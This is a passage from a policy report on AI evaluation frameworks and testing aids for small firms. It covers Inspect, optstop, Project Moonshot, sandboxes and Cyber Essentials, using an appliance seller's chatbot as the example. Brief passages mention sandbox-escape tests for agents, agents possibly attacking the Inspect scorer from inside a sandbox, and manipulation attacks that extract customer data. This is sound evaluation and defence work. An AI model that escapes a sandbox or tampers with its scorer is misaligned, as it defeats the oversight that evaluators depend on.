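5. Run the test with a single command and read the log, which contains the messages, the assistant's actions and the scores.

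A plain text search would miss a reply that spelled out the house number in words, so the seller might also have a model judge each reply. AISI's *Tutorial* shows how to do this in one line of code. Beginners could easily overlook that the model under test grades its own answers unless the user chooses a different judge.

Without a framework, the firm would have to write much more of the test itself.

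| Part of the work | What Inspect supplies | What the seller supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a model | Links to more than a dozen providers, and to models on the firm's own computers | An account and the fees |
| Test cases | Code that reads common file formats | The 200 messages and the addresses |
| Running the assistant | The loop in which a model uses a tool, sees the result and continues | The firm's instructions and the imitation order system |
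| Isolation | Ready-made links to sandboxes | A decision about what the assistant may reach |
| Marking | Text matching, multiple choice and judging by a model | A rule for what counts as a leak |
| Faults and overruns | Retries, resumption after a crash, and limits on time, messages and cost | The limits |
| Results | Logs, a viewer and tables for analysis | Someone to read them |

A good programmer could probably write a crude version of this test in a day, since it only has to send 200 messages and search the replies. It takes more work if the firm wants to compare three models from different companies, or if the run crashes after 1,400 conversations. A framework saves the most work in those cases, and it saves more on later tests than on the first.

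The seller could also start with a test that someone else has written. AISI's *Inspect Evals*, a companion collection, has more than 200, covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. It describes one that exposes AI agents to attacks, including attempts to manipulate them into handing over data. Running this test on several models could help the seller choose which one to buy.

### The Engineering Playbook

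A shop with one assistant can run Inspect on a laptop, but an organisation with thirty researchers and several unreleased models needs much more supporting infrastructure. AISI found that most teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. In June 2026, AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own methods and infrastructure, with links to the code it has released. AISI divides the work into five layers.

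The first layer, Evaluate, is the testing framework. The second, Isolate, covers sandboxes. AISI had already released sandboxing tools and advice on how much isolation a test needs. The advice divides isolation into three separate decisions: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and which networks the model can reach.

The host computer needs little protection in the appliance seller's test, because the assistant can't run programs of its own. The assistant should have no connection to the real order system or the internet. A Docker container, a common and lightweight kind of sandbox, is enough. A container is a poor choice if a researcher asks an agent to break out of its sandbox. For that, AISI offers a plug-in for virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and are harder to escape. A third plug-in handles tests that need many connected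 machines.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it. This helps keep an agent away from the program that scores it, but AISI is considering how to respond if future agents try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

Connect, the third layer, routes all researchers' requests to model companies through one point, so the organisation can keep records and control costs. Without it, each researcher might hold a separate password for each company, and nobody would know how much each researcher had spent. The fourth layer, Run, provides the researcher's working environment, including the machine, the data and the computing. The last, Scale, is for hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

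Only the first two layers are of much use to the appliance seller. The other three would help university laboratories, testing companies and governments that want an institute like AISI. There are far fewer of these than shops with chatbots, but each would save more because building such a platform takes a team of engineers.

### What users say they have saved

Apollo Research had used its own evaluation framework for about a year before it spent three months testing Inspect. In November 2024, it announced that it would build all its new evaluations in Inspect. AISI's announcement of the Playbook quotes Apollo as citing secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's inner workings as features that "would take us months to build ourselves".

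In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research said it expected Inspect to add features that would save the company months of work. Apollo also chose Inspect because converting its tests for partners who used different software had been painful, and because it was impressed that AISI's developers often added a feature the morning after a request.

Apollo also described disadvantages of switching. Converting its existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. A general framework is more complicated than one built for a single team, and Apollo would lose control over design decisions. For example, it disagreed with AISI about how strictly the code should check data types. The company still expected the benefits to outweigh the effort, but it published no estimate of the hours involved.

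METR built a free tool called Vivaria but now recommends Inspect for new projects. According to METR's *Vivaria*, the organisation is moving its own work to Inspect and winding down development of new features for Vivaria. Since METR had already paid to build Vivaria, it presumably expected maintaining and extending it to cost more than moving.

METR still had to write a lot of software. METR's *Hawk* describes a platform that runs Inspect tests on cloud computers, creates an isolated environment for each test, manages the passwords for model providers and stores the results in a database. Much of this corresponds to the Playbook's later layers, which AISI published only in 2026. METR has also released Hawk, so other organisations may not have to repeat this work.

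More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, up from about 50 in November 2024. Inspect Evals launched with "dozens" of ready-made evaluations and had more than 200 by June 2026. AISI also helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the sandboxing tools.

The evidence consists of testimonials and usage figures, and nobody seems to have measured the savings. Contributor counts give equal weight to someone who rewrote the core of the program and someone who corrected one spelling mistake. AISI chose which users to quote, and organisations that tried Inspect and gave up had no reason to write about it. The strongest evidence is that Apollo and METR abandoned working software they had paid for, which is a greater sacrifice than praising a free product. But both employ specialist engineers, so their experience is a poor guide to how well Inspect would work for a firm of forty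 people.

Measuring the savings would be fairly cheap. AISI could ask twenty programmers to build the address test, let half of them use Inspect, and compare the two groups' hours and the faults in their work. It could run the same trial with people from small businesses, many of whom might never finish.

### Ending a test early

Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the appliance seller should send each of its 200 messages more than once. Sending each message ten times would take 2,000 trials and cost about $880, assuming 44 cents a trial, the median cost of one task in the airline customer-service test.

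The seller could use a small pilot to choose the number of repeats. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) suggests running 100 questions ten times each. The results show how much answers to the same question vary and how much the questions differ from one another. Repeats average out only the first kind of variation, so further repeats add little once that variation, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the second kind.

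This still gives every question the same number of repeats, even if the assistant handles some of them perfectly every time. AISI's free tool optstop sets the number of repeats during the test. After each batch of trials, it calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability, by default 97%. It ends the test once this range is narrower than a target the user chose. It applies the same rule to individual questions, so it can stop repeating one and continue with the others.

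Optstop has a second rule for noisy results. It also ends the test if the interval has stopped shrinking, because more trials would add cost and very little information. A test that meets neither rule runs to its planned end.

For pass-or-fail tests, the statistical model behind the interval is

log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

where θᵢ is the chance of passing question i, μ is the general level of performance, σ is how much the questions differ, and zᵢ is how far question i lies from a typical one. The overall score is the average of all the θᵢ. Because optstop estimates everything together, a question with only two trials borrows information from the rest. Two passes out of two on one question don't count as proof that the assistant always gets it right.

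In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested optstop on nine evaluations, covering three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Each evaluation had about 200 questions and ten repeats. Pilditch ran all the trials, noted where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the final score. Optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials.

| Kind of score | Trials needed, of about 2,000 | Average saving | Average change in score (percentage points) |
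|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 318 to 815 | 73% | 0.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 152 to 857 | 75% | 0.1 |
| Continuous scale | 54 to 142 | 95% | 1.1 |

Tests with continuous scores need the fewest trials because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Tests generally need the most trials when a model passes about half the time, because its results are then hardest to predict. For the appliance seller, whose test is pass or fail, the $880 bill would fall to between $140 and $360.

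### What precision costs

Across the nine evaluations, stopping early changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Pilditch also compared the results question by question, using a strict limit for what counted as a negligible difference. Six evaluations met this limit. The other three were inconclusive, and two of those were pass-or-fail tests. In a pooled analysis of all nine, early stopping showed almost no overall tendency to raise or lower scores.

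The pooled result is good evidence that optstop isn't biased in general, but weaker evidence about any single pass-or-fail test. This is because pooling pulls uncertain results towards the more certain ones, most of which came from tests scored in other ways.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited data in each simulated test, and an alternative statistical model did no better.

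Rare events cause a different problem. If a trick makes the assistant leak an address once in 200 attempts, there is a 55% chance that 120 attempts will produce no leak. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which makes the test run longer.

Pilditch checked this safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, the test stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the test continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the experiment applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the standard threshold is 1%. The 2.7% estimate would have been above that threshold, so a firm that kept the standard settings might still stop too soon.

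The safeguard also works only for scores near zero, because AISI built it to detect when a model can occasionally do something difficult. If the appliance seller scores each protected address as a success, an assistant that leaks in 0.65% of trials will score 99.35% and get no extra caution. A business that worries about occasional failures has to score those failures as successes, so the seller should count each leak as a success.

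Users also have to choose a sensible target width. If the assistant misstates the returns policy in 2% of conversations, an interval five points wide, the setting in Pilditch's nine evaluations, might run from 0.5% to 5.5%. For a shop with 100,000 conversations a year, that means between 500 and 5,500 wrong answers. By the usual formula for independent trials, an interval of that width would need about 150 trials, but an interval one point wide would need roughly 3,700. The shop's planned 2,000 trials would be too few for the narrower interval, and early stopping couldn't help.

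None of the nine evaluations involved an agent, although savings matter most in agent tests. These tests tend to have fewer tasks and repeats. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, optstop will remove fewer trials from such designs, but each trial it removes may be expensive. The questions must also come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the test may end before it reaches the hard ones. Inspect does not shuffle questions by default.

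A cautious firm can first run optstop in shadow mode, as Pilditch did, so that it reports where it would have stopped while the full test continues. This does not shorten the first test, but it is worthwhile if the firm will repeat the test after every change to its assistant.

### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

Other governments have paid for testing software for different users. Dioptra, from the American standards body NIST, is a platform for testing how well AI models withstand attack. A researcher might alter a few pixels in each of 1,000 road-sign images, measure how far an image classifier's accuracy falls, add a defence and measure again. Dioptra records the settings and components so that another laboratory can repeat the experiment.

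Project Moonshot, from the foundation behind Singapore's AI Verify testing programme, tests language models and products built on them. It combines ready-made tests with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A user can pick a set of tests from a web page, connect a chatbot and get a report.

| Tool | Main purpose | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Building and running evaluations of language models and agents | Python programming |
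| Dioptra | Repeatable experiments on attacks and defences | Machine-learning research, and someone to run a server |
| Project Moonshot | Ready-made tests and red teaming for chatbots and similar products | A programmer to install it; much less for everyday use |

Project Moonshot looks like the best of the three for the appliance seller to try first, as long as its ready-made tests cover the right risks. Dioptra would suit a maker of vehicle camera systems much better than it would suit a shop.

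Before relying on any of these tools, a firm should check when the developers last updated it and how quickly they respond to bug reports. AISI updates Inspect often. The last part of its version number rose by 47 in about four months, from AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released on 20 May, to AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September. Frequent updates bring new features and fixes, but they also make tests built on the framework more likely to break. A small firm might do best to stay on one version and update it twice a year.

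### Keeping the tests working

Tests in Inspect Evals can stop working even if nobody changes them, because they rely on other people's software, including a Hugging Face library for loading datasets. According to the maintainers at Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, a new version of that library made some evaluations stop working. Such changes can also alter an evaluation's behaviour without anyone noticing, which is worse because the user still gets a score.

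AISI set up Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute in 2024. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. A shared collection addresses both problems only if someone checks the tests added to it.

Abbas and colleagues described their first eight months of maintaining the collection, which then had a little over 70 evaluations. Much of the code that researchers had published with their papers was faulty, and the papers often left out details needed to reproduce the results, such as the exact model settings. The maintainers aimed to match each published score to within 5%. Larger differences were common, and someone had to investigate each one.

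They also had to read logs by hand to check that a capable model or a person could complete the tasks. Someone had to repeat the manual tests whenever an evaluation was updated. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers did much of the conversion work in five-week programmes. Each group had a project manager, whose time added to the cost.

Checking a copy of a test also costs model fees, so contributors often ran a random sample, spending no more than $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the questions. Samples this small provide only weak evidence that a copy is accurate. If the published score is 80% and the contributor runs 100 questions once each, a perfect copy would miss that score by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time, and a faulty copy could easily score within five points of it by luck.

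Mistakes matter more in a shared collection of tests than in a test used by one organization, because they can affect many users' results. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in Inspect Evals could affect research wherever people use it. They also worry that evaluators will all come to rely on the same tests and miss whatever those tests leave out.

AISI paid for maintenance, and Coefficient Giving supported the volunteer programmes. By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 evaluations, and the maintainers asked AISI to increase their team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3. AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to include VAT, so the team instead shrank to 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months.

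Arcadia Impact then asked private donors for $50,000. It calculated that without the money it would have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within a few days. Staff at AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had complained that they didn't fully trust the evaluations and had to run their own checks, so both governments were paying for duplicate work that the shared collection was meant to prevent.

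One of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which had adopted Inspect the year before. He gave $10,000 from a grantmaking budget and commented that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Other users could let donors like Hobbhahn pay, as often happens with a public good.

Private money has also paid for work on Inspect itself. The contributor behind the Manifund project *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* planned to work for two months, worked for seven, and had 56 changes accepted across the Inspect family of tools. This was generous, but relying on such generosity is a risky way to maintain software that governments use to test AI models before release.

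Maintenance would cost little compared with research grants. At £53,000 a quarter, it would come to £212,000 a year, less than 1% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If the collection saved each team that used it two weeks of an engineer's time, worth perhaps £4,000, the savings from 53 teams a year would cover that cost. Covering the larger staff that Arcadia Impact wanted, at about £90,000 a quarter, would take 90 teams. The £4,000 is a guess, but the collection has users in several governments and many research groups, so either number seems achievable.

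Funders neglect maintenance, perhaps because new evaluations make better announcements than repaired ones. A simple remedy would be to set aside part of each software grant for upkeep, perhaps a fifth of the original cost every year, for as long as the funder expects people to use the software. A funder that no longer wants to keep paying should say so publicly, because an abandoned test is more dangerous if it still runs than if it has disappeared.

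The arrangements have changed again since 2025, and Generality Labs, another London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault, with logs that demonstrate it, or add a link to an evaluation they host themselves. This should reduce the time staff spend reviewing strangers' code. But it also leaves more of the maintenance to the people who wrote each evaluation, and Abbas and colleagues found research code to be unreliable.

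### What the firm still has to provide

Users of the free software still have to provide or pay for computing. Most evaluations in the collection need only half a gigabyte of memory, so an ordinary office computer can handle a simple test, but some agent evaluations need 32 gigabytes. Generality Labs recommends about 100 gigabytes of disk space to run the whole collection comfortably. The larger expense is the model developer's charge for each trial. The Playbook's fifth layer explains how to host a very large open-weight model, but readers need their own access to a supercomputer.

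Users also need access to the model, which a testing framework cannot provide. The appliance seller already has access because it pays to use the model in its product. An outside researcher who wants to test a system before release, or examine its inner workings, needs the developer's permission.

Skill is the hardest thing for a small firm to obtain. Suppose the seller runs all 2,000 trials and finds no leaks. By a common rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit would be 0.15% if all 2,000 trials were independent. But the seller tried only 200 different messages, ten times each, and an assistant that resists a message once will usually resist it again. If the repeats add almost no information, the limit is closer to 3/200, or 1.5%.

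Someone also needs to read the log to find out why there were no leaks. The assistant may have correctly refused to share addresses with strangers, or the imitation order system may have been disconnected, leaving the assistant with no addresses to reveal. Inspect's companion program can have a model read every conversation and flag refusals or signs of a faulty set-up, if the person running the test thinks to ask for it.

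## Guidance, checklists and test facilities for smaller organisations

The appliance seller can download Inspect for free but may have nobody on staff who can write a test or interpret the log. Most deployers are in this position. Public bodies offer them simpler help, ranging from lists of what can go wrong to supervised trials. However, a British questionnaire remained a draft, and the EU has given its member countries another year to set up their trials.

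| Task | Tool | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what could go wrong | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Playbook (US) | Available, voluntary |
| Deciding what could go wrong | Guidance for small US firms under the bill H.R. 3679 | Passed by one house of Congress, not law |
| Documenting how a firm manages AI | AI Management Essentials (UK) | Abandoned in February 2026 |
| Documenting how a firm manages AI | AI Verify (Singapore) | Available, voluntary |
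| Running ready-made tests | Starter Kit (Singapore) | Version 1.0 since January 2026 |
| Turning legal duties into tests | COMPL-AI (Swiss and Bulgarian researchers) | Available as free software |
| Trying a product with outside help | Global AI Assurance Sandbox (Singapore) | Open since July 2025 |
| Trying a product with outside help | Regulatory sandboxes (EU) | Due in every member country by August 2027 |
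| Trying a product with outside help | Testing and experimentation facilities (EU) | Open in four sectors |

### Deciding what could go wrong

NIST, the American standards body, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of any size. It groups the work under four headings. Under "Map", the appliance seller would write down what its assistant does and whom it could hurt. It would note that the assistant can look up orders, talks to the public and sometimes gets questions about gas. "Measure" means finding out how often the assistant goes wrong, and "Manage" means deciding what to do about each risk. "Govern" covers the arrangements for doing this work, such as which manager can switch the assistant off. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each part.

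A few hours spent writing down risks could do a lot of good. Someone who lists "gas" as a risk may well decide to send every message about a gas smell straight to a person, which takes no evaluation and very little money.

The full framework is much longer, with 72 outcomes for an organisation to work towards. At two hours each, they would take 144 hours, or nearly four weeks of one person's time. A firm of forty people should skip most of them, but choosing which to skip requires some of the expertise it lacks.

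The *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (H.R. 3679), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have NIST write or find simpler material that suits a wide range of small businesses and includes case studies from firms of different sizes. The Small Business Administration's partners would distribute it. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 23 February 2026. The Senate sent it to its commerce committee, where it remained in August, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to lawmakers. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

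Even if it became law, the bill might not do much to reduce risk. It provides no new money and is mostly about helping small firms adopt AI. NIST's risk framework appears only as one of the existing resources that the new material must mention. After four years, NIST would have to report to Congress on how people had used the material and what they thought of it, but nobody would have to check whether firms had changed anything.

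### Documenting how a firm manages AI

In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft self-assessment questionnaire, *AI Management Essentials*. Its questions covered the organisation rather than its products, on matters such as its AI policy, its record of the AI systems it uses and its handling of risk. DSIT was also considering whether to require companies that sell AI to the government to complete it.

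Most of the 65 people and organisations that responded to the consultation liked the draft, but DSIT dropped it and explained why in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026). The draft gave every organisation the same questions, whatever its size and whether it built AI or bought it. Respondents warned that small firms would struggle with the technical terms, and that firms using another company's model often could not see how the vendor had trained it. The appliance seller could not have answered questions about the training data, because only the developer knows where it came from.

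DSIT now plans narrower guidance for small firms that deploy AI, which is the right audience, but it has given no date. When it abandoned the questionnaire, it also abandoned the plan to use it in government purchasing, which respondents overwhelmingly expected to give firms a strong incentive to improve. DSIT could perhaps have kept that incentive by cutting the questionnaire to a dozen questions that any deployer can answer.

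Singapore's AI Verify, which dates from 2022, requires more of a firm. It combines technical tests with a checklist covering principles such as transparency and human oversight, and the firm must support its answers with evidence. The original tests were for models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applications, so the appliance seller would use the checklist but need other tests for its chatbot.

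Documentation mainly helps a firm notice steps it has missed. A firm could answer every question honestly and still have an AI assistant that promises customers refunds the firm does not offer.

### The appliance seller runs a ready-made test

For chatbots, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models (LLMs). IMDA drew on tests at more than 30 companies and on comments from more than 60. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered four risks. These match the appliance seller's original worries fairly well.

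| The seller's worry | Risk in the Starter Kit | What the seller must add |
|---|---|---|
| Promising a refund that the firm does not offer | Hallucination, or made-up statements | The returns policy, and questions with correct answers |
| Giving out another customer's address | Data disclosure | A copy of the assistant with invented customers |
| Letting a stranger talk it into a discount | Adversarial attack | A list of the discounts it may give |
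| Telling someone with a gas leak to keep cooking | Undesirable content, in part | The correct safety advice |

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, has built Starter Kit tests into its free testing software, Project Moonshot. Once a programmer has installed Moonshot, the seller could test for data disclosure by following the steps in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*:

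1. Connect Moonshot to the assistant by entering its access key.
2. Select "Data Disclosure" from the list of Starter Kit tests.
3. Choose a second model to judge the assistant's replies, and enter the key for that model too. The foundation's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the seller would probably do better with a newer one.
4. Name the test, choose how many prompts to send and click "Run".
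5. Download a report with a grade from A to E, or a file with the detailed results.

After installation, this might take an hour. The seller does not have to write any test messages, program a scorer or decide what score counts as good. At step 1, it does need to use the copy with invented customers. If the assistant is connected to real orders and a test message succeeds, Moonshot will send a real customer's address to whichever company runs the judging model.

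If the seller chooses 50 prompts and sees no leaks, the grade is an A, but by the 3/n rule of thumb the assistant could still leak in up to 6% of similar attempts. With 500 different prompts, the limit would be 0.6%. The result applies only to the kinds of message tested. Prompts written for chatbots in general may not include, for example, a caller who claims to be collecting a neighbour's cooker.

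Companies with more resources have found the same limitation. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 organisations' AI applications. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the testers rarely used ready-made sets of questions, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly used questions specific to the application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. The appliance seller can start with the ready-made test but should then add twenty or thirty messages based on what its own customers ask.

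### Turning legal duties into tests

COMPL-AI is a set of tests for checking language models against the EU's AI Act. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in 2024. A legal requirement such as robustness can't be tested until someone decides what to measure, so the researchers matched requirements in the Act to existing public tests. For robustness, these include checks on whether a model still answers correctly when someone rewords a question. The researchers tried COMPL-AI on 12 well-known models and found weaknesses in the models' robustness, safety and fairness, and in some of the public tests.

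If the appliance seller builds the high-risk version of its assistant, which sorts job applications, COMPL-AI could help it avoid a model with a marked bias against women. But COMPL-AI tests only the model, while the Act applies to the finished system, including the firm's instructions to the model and the staff who act on its rankings. The mapping from law to tests is also the researchers' own interpretation, and the future official harmonised standards may require different tests.

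### Trying a product under supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a company agrees a plan with a regulator, then develops and tests its product for a limited time before release, sometimes with real users. Under the AI Act, small firms generally pay nothing to take part. If they follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined under the Act, though they must still compensate anyone they harm.

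For the job-application tool, the plan might have the system rank 500 old applications while experienced recruiters rank the same ones without seeing its answers. If the firm had misunderstood a duty, the regulator could object early, and fixing the mistake would cost the firm much less than it would after launch. At the end, the firm gets a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. A sandbox is therefore most useful to a firm with an unusual product or an unclear legal position. The returns assistant is an ordinary product with a clear legal position, so a regulator would have little reason to spend weeks on it.

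Every EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by August 2026, but legislators have moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A firm that joins a sandbox opening on that date will have four months to agree a plan, run the trial and fix any problems it finds before the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Some countries, including Spain, started earlier.

The EU and its member countries also fund testing and experimentation facilities for AI in healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. These offer equipment and realistic settings that a small company could not afford to build, such as a field for testing a weeding robot. They are much more useful to firms that make physical products than to shops that use chatbots.

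Singapore uses "sandbox" differently again. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the successor to the 2025 pilot, introduces organisations that use generative AI to specialist testers, who work with them for up to three months and then publish a case study. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), participants get neither a software environment nor regulatory approval. Applications must also add to what the organisers know. This suits a government that wants to learn, but it may exclude the appliance seller, since the pilot already covered a customer-service chatbot. What the organisers learn should reach such firms later through free guidance. It is also contributing to a proposed international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

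### What the EU's 2026 changes did for small firms

The European Union postponed the sandboxes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Several of the amendments help smaller companies, but they mostly depend on documents that officials must write.

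| Change | Who benefits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept | Small, medium and "small mid-cap" firms | A form from the Commission |
| A simpler quality management system | Independent small and medium-sized firms; previously only those with fewer than ten staff | Guidelines from the Commission |
| A simpler assessment of effects on people's rights, which can reuse a data-protection assessment | Deployers that must make such an assessment | A questionnaire from the EU's AI Office |
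| A lighter duty to train staff about AI | Every company that builds or uses AI | Nothing, though the Commission must publish examples |
| Priority in an EU-wide sandbox | Small, medium and small mid-cap firms | The AI Office choosing to create one |

Small mid-caps are companies too large for the usual definition of a small or medium-sized firm but with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover below €150 million. The trade association ACT had lobbied for their inclusion and welcomes it in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). Their inclusion means that a firm's paperwork need not increase sharply when it hires its 250th employee.

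The simpler quality system could save firms the most money, given how much the 2021 study expected a full one to cost. Nobody can say how much until firms can use the guidelines, and the European Union requires the simplified system to give the same level of protection as a full one. Ownership rules will also exclude some small firms, such as a start-up with eleven employees in which a larger manufacturer owns a 30% stake.

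The EU-wide sandbox would cover AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines. Few small firms would qualify, because few make their own general-purpose models. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on a model from OpenAI or Mistral would normally have to use a national sandbox instead.

Only the training change in the table matters for the appliance seller's returns assistant. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A one-hour session on when staff should take over from the assistant would be a sensible start.

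### Who uses these tools

Almost all the published evidence on AI tools for small firms describes what governments have offered, and very little describes what firms did next. Singapore's pilot is the best-documented exception, but many of its participants were not small. The AI Verify Foundation lists 17 deployers, including the banks UOB and Standard Chartered, the operator of Changi Airport, a hospital and the drug company MSD. The pilot also included specialist start-ups, but no ordinary small business such as a shop.

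Each deployer worked with at least one specialist testing firm. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025) describes the effort as "hundreds of hours". If that means 200 to 900 hours, the average was about 12 to 53 hours per application, but participants stressed that they needed human experts at every stage. One tester, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for organisations without such experts. He has an interest in the subject because he sells testing, but his complaint fits the rest of the evidence.

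The pilot's organisers wanted to learn how to test applications, build a market for testing and improve their software. None of these aims required them to measure whether the applications caused fewer problems afterwards. They also chose participants that already wanted outside testing. The pilot is therefore good evidence that organisations can test real applications with expert help, but it tells us almost nothing about what a small firm will do with a free guidance document.

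The number of downloads doesn't show whether a checklist changes what firms do. Suppose a government spends £300,000 on a checklist and 1,000 firms download it. 200 finish it and 80 change how they run their AI, but 50 of those 80 would have made the change anyway. The checklist has therefore changed what 30 firms do, at a cost of £10,000 each, although an official could report a cost of £300 per download. Some of the 30 may only have written a policy that staff don't read.

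Governments have offered small firms help with other risks for much longer, and two British and American programmes have at least some measurements.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies organisations for basic protection against cyber-attacks. A firm pays a fee and answers questions about its firewalls, secure settings, access controls, protection against malicious software, and updates. A board member signs off the answers and an assessor reviews them. The certificate lasts a year. DSIT had planned to base the format of AI Management Essentials loosely on a Cyber Essentials tool.

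Take-up among small firms is low. These are the shares of British private businesses that held a certificate in 2023, nearly nine years after the launch, from DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024):

| Size of firm | Share certified |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 12.6% |
| 250 staff or more | 30.8% |

About one in 26 firms the size of the appliance seller had a certificate. Fewer than 1% of all eligible organisations did, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out when ministers celebrated the scheme's tenth anniversary. But the scheme reaches more organisations than it certifies. In a 2023 survey, 20% of businesses reported having all five protections, and 13% of the uncertified organisations in DSIT's evaluation had used the scheme's published guidance.

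DSIT's researchers asked certified organisations why they had first joined. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it. DSIT gave up this incentive when it dropped the AI questionnaire.

To measure the scheme's effects, the researchers surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. They weighted the answers so the two groups had a similar mix of sizes and locations. Among the users, 82% were confident that the five protections had made them safer, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But the organisations that had never joined rated their own understanding about as highly. DSIT suspects they were overconfident, which is plausible, but that is also a good reason not to rely on the users' self-assessments.

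The groups probably differed in other ways too. Certification bodies sent the survey to their customers, and nobody knows how many ignored it. Of the uncertified organisations that researchers telephoned, only 6% took part. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the protections without the scheme. If they are right, the scheme changed much less than the other answers imply, though some said in interviews that certification had exposed gaps they didn't know about.

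Insurance records are more objective. DSIT cites a finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same cyber insurance policy. By October 2024 the figure was 92%, and in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* the minister responsible took it as proof that the scheme works.

Fewer claims among certified firms would not prove that the certificate reduces risk, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims a year for every 100 policies and careless firms make 10. If only the careful firms get certificates, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims than the rest even if the certificate has no effect. Comparing firms with the same policy does not solve this, because careful and careless firms can buy the same policy.

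The evidence that the protections themselves work is stronger. According to DSIT, a 2019 study by Such and colleagues identified 137 known security weaknesses that each affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The five protections fully dealt with 69% of these weaknesses and partly with another 29%. Together, the study and the insurance data make it likely that the scheme prevents some attacks, but they don't show how many.

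AI has no equivalent yet of the five protections in Cyber Essentials. Installing updates helps nearly every firm with a computer, and an assessor can check that it has been done, but whether an AI assistant gives the right advice about a gas hob depends on the product and the customer's question. Cyber Essentials also involves a fee, an outside check and a yearly renewal, so even a large effect would be weak evidence about a free checklist with none of these. Its low take-up is probably more relevant to AI. If only 3.8% of small firms get certified against a well-known threat, voluntary AI guidance is unlikely to reach more of them unless customers or contracts require it.

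### Free safety visits to small workplaces

An adviser who visits the premises can do much more than a questionnaire. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a programme, separate from its inspections, that gives small and medium-sized workplaces free, confidential advice on preventing injuries. It makes about 27,000 visits a year to workplaces that together employ more than 1.25 million people, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) On-site Consultation Program* (2015). That is about 46 workers per visit, so a typical client is not much bigger than the appliance seller.

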